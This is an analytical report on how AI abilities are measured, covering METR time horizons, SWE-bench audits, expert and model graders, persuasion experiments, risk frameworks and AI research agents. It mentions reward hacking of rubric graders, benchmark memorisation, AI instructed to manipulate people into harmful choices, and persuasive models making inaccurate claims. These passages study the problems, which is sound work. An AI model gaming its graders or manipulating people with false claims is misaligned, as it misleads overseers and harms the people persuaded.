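Growth looks faster in recent years, but the measured speed depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged collection, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 131 days since 2023. On the original collection, it has doubled every 165 days since 2023. Most of this difference comes from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place at horizons of one to four hours, where the original collection had only 14 tasks.

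Measuring models on software becomes expensive once they can do a day's work, even though a program does the scoring. To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it needs to know how long those tasks take people. Four timed attempts at a 16-hour task would take up to 64 hours of skilled work. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged collection that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

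### How far the trend reaches

Most critics object to applying the trend beyond METR's tasks, and METR agrees with much of their criticism. METR explains on its tracker that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, and it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. But the original paper left room for a broader reading. It extrapolated to software tasks that take people a month, and suggested that an AI with such a horizon "may be significantly generally capable" because different abilities had tended to improve together.

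Nathan Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph*, which says it is hard to tell what of substance the graph shows because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. If all the human times were ten times too long, correcting them would make every horizon a tenth as long. At a four-month doubling time, the trend would reach each horizon about 13 months later, but its slope would be the same.

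Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated ability without converting it into time, the results tracked METR's closely. But they see no reason why tasks longer than METR's current ones should fit the same curve.

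Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that the graph covers only software. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (204 and 207 days), so a stricter standard would delay the trend without slowing it. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* later reported that on the original task collection this model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. This is only one model, but Marcus is right that the usual chart can rise without much improvement in reliability.

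Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring selects for well-defined tasks and that AI improves more slowly at real work. His evidence is OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That would be a difference in growth rate, which undermines forecasts from the chart more than a fixed handicap would. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they address it more directly than another benchmark would.

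METR's newer work on the pace of AI development has the same limitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a November report for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It cautioned that the underlying index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also said the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

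## Automatic graders against human reviewers in coding and office work

Even in coding, a test suite covers only part of what makes work good. It can't easily check whether the documentation is clear or whether other people could maintain the code. A set of indicators with the right balance of domains could therefore still give a misleading picture of each domain.

In open-source projects, the programmers in charge, called maintainers, review each proposed code change, or patch, and either merge it or ask for improvements. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most prominent coding benchmarks, grades patches with tests instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each of the 500 problems comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before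 a person resolved the problem, and it writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass all the tests, some of which check that it solves the problem and others that it hasn't broken anything else.

### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

METR's *Research Update* describes a small August 2025 comparison of tests with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

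Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task took a maintainer. Patches that failed the tests had these faults about as often, so in this small sample the test results did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work.

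METR's reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, which weakens the comparison. They also didn't review any human patches in the same way, and a strict enough reviewer might have rejected those too.

### What the maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with both problems. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for tasks in the benchmark. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, though they may have recognized some by their style.

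METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Because all of these had once been good enough to merge, METR treats 68% as the score that good work would get from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

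After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge their work. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers accepted about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

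The gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. On the other hand, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault among the test-passing patches in 2025, which may have made the gap smaller.

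Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others broke other code or passed the tests without solving the problem. The reasons for rejection also show progress that acceptance rates alone do not. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the newer model's failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

METR's main caveat is that each agent submitted its patch only once, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The result is therefore about how much finished work agents deliver without help, and METR doesn't claim that they are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

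### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

As with time horizons, a growing gap would distort forecasts more than a fixed one, and METR found some sign that the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this estimate depends heavily on which data are used. Positive numbers in the table mean that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores.

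| Data | Difference in growth (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, all three projects | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The overall difference in growth between test scores and acceptance is less than twice its standard error, so it isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. Leaving out one model, GPT-5, cuts the difference by more than half and makes it indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, acceptance may even have grown faster than test scores. METR calls the finding suggestive at most. It is similarly cautious about time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls from about 50 minutes to 8 when it is based on maintainers' decisions instead of test scores, but the data can't show whether horizons also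 grow more slowly.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, it reported an audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

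In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the problem description. For instance, one human patch fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three although the description includes only one.

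The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model. It comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 problems are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit. The benchmark could therefore make progress near the top of the scale look slower than it was.

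Memorization, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one case, its reasoning showed that it knew the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history, according to METR. But OpenAI published examples that others can check.

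The audit also matters for METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may be consistent with OpenAI's result, because a model can write a bad patch for a problem with a bad test, and OpenAI deliberately chose hard problems. But METR's check was small, and METR didn't pick the patches at random. If maintainers would accept a fifth of the patches that fail, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

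As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and also uses tests to score them. Within eight months, the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and by July 2026 OpenAI had audited that benchmark too.

### Expert judges for office work

OpenAI's preferred remedy is to have experts judge whole pieces of work, which it calls expensive "but increasingly necessary". Its template is a broad test of office work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo, and takes a professional about seven hours on average.

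For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade every result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, evaluating one model takes about a year of full-time expert work.

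In 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting and correct its mistakes, together with some changes to how it ran, raised its win rate by about five points. Presentation evidently mattered to the experts, so a program that checked only the figures in a spreadsheet would have missed much of what they cared about.

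A win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Someone monitoring AI for harm would want that 3% reported separately.

Human grading doesn't make the tasks realistic either. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, and its instructions specify exactly what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

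### Replacing the experts with a model

To make grading cheaper, OpenAI trained a model to grade by comparing pieces of work, as the experts did. It agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise that these figures are close, but say the grader is not a full substitute for experts.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference in accuracy is larger than five points. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

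q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82, so an expert would be wrong in about 18% of comparisons. A grader that is right with probability r agrees with an expert with probability qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.66 gives r ≈ 0.75, so the grader would be wrong in about 25% of comparisons.

The gap widens when several experts vote. On the same assumptions, a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Asking the same model three times would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. The calculation ignores ties, and in office work there may be no true answer about which of two documents is better. Still, it shows why measuring a grader's agreement with a single expert makes the grader look better than it is.

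Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has replaced the experts entirely. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks. For each comparison, one of three model graders, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, picks the better of two models' work without seeing the models' names. Using graders from three companies limits the effect of any grader's preference for work like its own, but it can't remove a bias that all three share. The 66% agreement applies to OpenAI's 2025 grader and may not hold for these newer ones.

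The results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated model should win more often. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists these top ratings as of late November 2026.

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1840 to 1892 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 1832 to 1882 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829 to 1883 |

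The intervals overlap almost completely, so the order of these three means little. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of nine points corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons.

The ratings also don't show how the models compare with people. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the version from June 2026 set the work of human experts at about 1000. The current version instead fixes one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it. A rating of 1866 therefore means that other models judge a model's work to be better than its rivals'. METR suspects that GDPval-AA overstates real usefulness in much the same way as SWE-bench Verified does.

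What a model grader buys is speed and breadth. The November table already included models released that month, which would be difficult if each one required a year of expert time. Model graders also let monitors track work that no ordinary program could score. In version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability, tests that a program scores alone make up 40% of the total. Model graders have a part in the other 60%, though for 25 of those points they only compare an answer with a known correct one. Human graders have no part in it. (GDPval-AA itself left the index with version 5.0.)

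### What a rubric leaves out

A common way to make model graders more reliable is to give them a rubric, a list of specific criteria that each piece of work either meets or doesn't. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, uses rubrics alongside tests to address the problem METR found. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the rubric marks as essential.

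Cognition claims that its own benchmark, FrontierCode, wrongly accepts bad work 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. As with FrontierMath, much of the expense is in writing the tasks. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each one, so the 100 tasks in the main set would have taken at least 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Rubrics can list what good work should contain, but they can't list every false statement a model might add. Artificial Analysis encountered this problem in a test of legal work that it runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test's rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria per task, and the headline score used to be the share of criteria a model met. Harvey then asked human experts to choose between answers. When two answers were otherwise thorough, invented facts were a main reason experts preferred one over the other.

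Artificial Analysis has since added a separate check that compares each document with the case files. A single serious fabrication now reduces the task's score to zero, however many criteria the work meets. But the check doesn't cover whether the model has cited the law correctly.

Some graders can't catch fabrications because they don't see the evidence. On GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions about long documents, the grader gets the question, the model's answer and one criterion, but not the document. In another Artificial Analysis test, of business projects lasting several weeks, the grader's instructions are to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a citation could pass even if the source doesn't support the claim.

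These gaps would matter more if developers trained models against the same kind of rubric, because that would encourage reward hacking. METR noted in 2025 that the gap between tests and human review might be temporary if model graders could give useful rewards for qualities such as clear documentation. But rubric scores would also rise if a model only learned to satisfy the grader. To tell the difference, researchers would have to train a model against a rubric, then ask experts who hadn't seen the rubric to compare the model's work from before and after training. Neither METR's studies nor GDPval included such an experiment.

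## Persuasion, which takes human participants to measure

To find out how many people a message would persuade, researchers have to try it on people and check whether their opinions change. Nobody can tell just by reading the message, the way an expert can grade a legal memo by reading it.

### What a credible measurement needs

Suppose researchers want to measure how well a chatbot can build support for a new tax. They ask participants to rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100, let them chat with the bot, and then ask again. The ratings might have changed anyway, for instance because participants have had longer to think about the tax, so the researchers need a control group that chats about something unrelated. They also have to assign people to the groups at random, because people who would choose to discuss tax with a chatbot may be unusually easy or hard to persuade.

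Comparing the chatbot with human persuaders shows whether it can do anything they can't. Campaigns already pay canvassers to change minds, and if a canvasser can raise support as much as the chatbot does, the chatbot is cheaper but no better at persuasion.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard rule gives the number of people in each group as

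n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much they vary from person to person, and δ is the difference between the groups' average ratings. The 16 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one.

Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points and a new model moves people 2 points further than the old one. The researchers would need 16 × 625 / 4 = 2,500 people per group, or 5,000 in total. To detect a 1-point difference, they would need four times as many.

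Asking for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after makes the experiment cheaper because it needs fewer participants. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second, and 900 people per group are enough. But each new model still requires hundreds or thousands of new conversations.

### AI against debating champions and canvassers

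*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that have all of these features, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team published the preprint in June 2026 and followed up with the participants in September.

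In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the statement again.

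The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Most of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

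The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
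| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

In another version of the analysis, which estimates AI's effect separately in each experiment, AI led the uncoached debaters by an estimated 6.0 points. AI was ahead on all ten issues, and none of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have done nothing or closed a good part of their gap with the AI.

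AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at roughly their length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead may therefore be much smaller in a spoken conversation, where it would have to talk at a pace people can follow. The experiments also tested canvassers in an unfamiliar medium, talking to strangers, with copying and pasting disabled. Salespeople, politicians or a participant's own friends might do better.

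### The price of tracking persuasion

The intervals in the table imply that the experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points. That is enough to show that AI beats these groups of people, but not to detect many of the smaller gains a new model might make over the previous one.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. At that rate, the illustrative comparison of two models with 5,000 people would cost £14,000 for the conversations alone. Conversations with human canvassers cost much more, since the canvassers earned £140 an hour, but researchers wouldn't have to repeat them for every model if later experiments used similar participants and issues. Collecting the data also took seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026, whereas a developer can report a new model's mathematics scores on the day of its release.

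Researchers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 participants. Post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would turn an effect of 10 points into one of about 15. The researchers expect model size and tailoring messages to the individual to matter less.

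A test of a model with its ordinary settings could therefore greatly underestimate what a campaign could achieve by training the model to persuade. A monitor also can't safely infer persuasiveness from a general index of AI ability. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Cheaper substitutes

A monitor could avoid recruiting people by having a model grade persuasive messages, or by having a model play the listener and report its opinion before and after the conversation. A program can run thousands of simulated conversations in the time it takes to recruit a few participants. But a thousand listeners simulated by one model would tend to share the same mistakes, so they aren't equivalent to a thousand people. To validate either substitute, researchers would have to rank the same persuaders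 with it and with human participants, and check whether the rankings agree.

A model grader that recognises and penalises false claims could give low marks to messages that persuade people effectively. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

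A simpler measure, the number of factual claims in each conversation, did better. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to count these claims, whether true or false. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal AI, and was 4.2 points less persuasive.

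This measure still can't replace participants. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed-down AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The experiments also don't show that claims cause the effect, because slowing the AI down changed the length and timing of its messages too. If developers trained a model to score well on this measure, it could learn to list facts that nobody finds convincing.

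*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers instructed AI to manipulate people into harmful choices, for example in simulated investments and in preferences between dietary supplements. AI was least effective on health, and its success in one domain didn't predict its success in another. Even an experiment with thousands of participants therefore measures persuasion only on the subjects it includes.

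The DeepMind researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts. The counts measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, not how often it succeeds. King reports signs that some tactics are more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, but says researchers don't yet understand why.

### Does laboratory persuasion matter outside the laboratory?

These experiments may greatly exaggerate AI's real influence. Participants were paid to focus on a political argument for about 14 minutes, which few people would do in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each person, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

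Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The remaining AI effect is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, since it was still present months later.

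As a rough estimate, if a tenth of voters had one such conversation with AI, average opinion among all voters would move by about 1.3 points immediately, and 0.2 points of that shift would remain after ten months. That remaining shift could decide only a very close vote. But people may talk to chatbots many times, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

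The best reply to the objection comes from the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour instead of opinions. AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

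Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI's lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers is better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. At the follow-up about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

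A fading effect matters less when someone only has to act once. A charity keeps the money even if the donor's enthusiasm fades the next day, and the same goes for a vote cast on the day of a conversation or a payment to a fraudster. The donation result shows that AI can influence such actions when it already has a person's attention. It doesn't resolve the objection about reach, because these participants were also in a paid study. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than giving away savings.

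### How risk frameworks treat persuasion

Measuring persuasiveness is expensive, so whether a company does it depends largely on whether its own safety policy or outside rules call for it. If it were cheap, a company could test every model, even if it didn't consider the risk serious.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April of that year. To qualify for tracking, a risk must now meet five criteria:

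1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm wasn't possible in the same form without advanced AI.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

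Difficulty of measurement is therefore a formal reason to leave a risk out, but OpenAI didn't give it as the reason for dropping persuasion. It said that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Instead of using the framework, it would rely on measures such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

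The rest of the framework also suggests that difficulty of measurement wasn't the main reason. OpenAI created a separate group of "Research Categories", partly for abilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. It put five subjects there, including nuclear and radiological risks, which it said it couldn't fully study outside a classified setting. If measurement had been the main obstacle, persuasion would have fit naturally in this group. The definition of severity probably mattered more, because a manipulated election could do great damage without causing deaths or financial losses that anyone could count.

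Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal, and thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The decision may not be final, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models takes the opposite approach. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess all four. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour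 in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

The EU code does not exempt manipulation for being hard to measure. Its suggestions for showing that an evaluation is sound include large enough samples, statistical power and controls for confounding variables, all of which a persuasion experiment needs. But it also lets a developer classify a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one partly because the new model scores no higher on "light-weight benchmarks". For persuasion, benchmarks that replace human participants are reliable only if they have been checked against experiments with people.

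Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). King, of Google, calls testing for manipulation "inherently difficult" because it involves subtle changes in thought and behaviour that vary by topic, culture and context. Google has still used these evaluations to test models such as Gemini 3 Pro, and it has released the materials so that others can repeat the studies.

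The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes research on manipulation as "nascent" and labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. Google doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as substantial or how long it must last, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a 13-point shift that shrinks to 2 points within a year qualifies.

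## Scientific judgment and the worth of research results

Scientific judgment is the ability to choose problems worth working on, design informative experiments, and tell whether a result matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls much the same ability research taste, and says people are still better at it than AI. A persuasion experiment needs thousands of participants, but each supplies a rating within minutes, whereas judging a piece of research can take years, and experts may still disagree about it.

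### Why judgment is costly to score

Open research questions don't come with answers, as FrontierMath problems do, so researchers usually rely on peer review, in which other experts read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Those experts often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, because only the first committee then accepts 12.5% of the papers, which is half of what it accepts in total.

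Noise in peer review makes it easy to overstate what AI can do. Suppose reviewers accept a mediocre paper 10% of the time. A developer who submits 20 AI-written papers then has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can leave the rejections unreported.

Later research that builds on a paper is a better test of its worth, but by the time that research appears, developers will have replaced the model that wrote the paper. Often the most useful comparison is never available. A laboratory that funds one of five proposals sees only that proposal's results, so it can't tell whether a modest success was the best choice or the worst.

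### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues got expert verdicts quickly by using questions that experts had just spent months on. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public and gave it to an AI agent. Researchers who had written the submissions then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, a form of open-world evaluation, in which people judge a long task in a real setting.

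The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The "TabPFN" question was how to design an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions less accurate and had to use a distinctive feature of this type of model.

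Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to the web and credits for renting graphics processors. The agents reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The original authors still rejected both papers.

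| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2 | 1 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, which included "cheerful" and "verbose". It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected to its main conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work, because the agent had tried only a few signals and found that none of those worked. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

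Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never revised its approach after that.

The agents also had plenty of warning. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

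Many of the AI reviewer's objections matched the human experts'. If such a reviewer can tell good research from bad, a developer could use its verdicts as a training reward. By Wei's "verifier's law", AI's scientific judgment might then improve quickly. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### How much two rejections prove

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent used real data that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. It still ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one. The paper reports no score from the original authors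 for this run.

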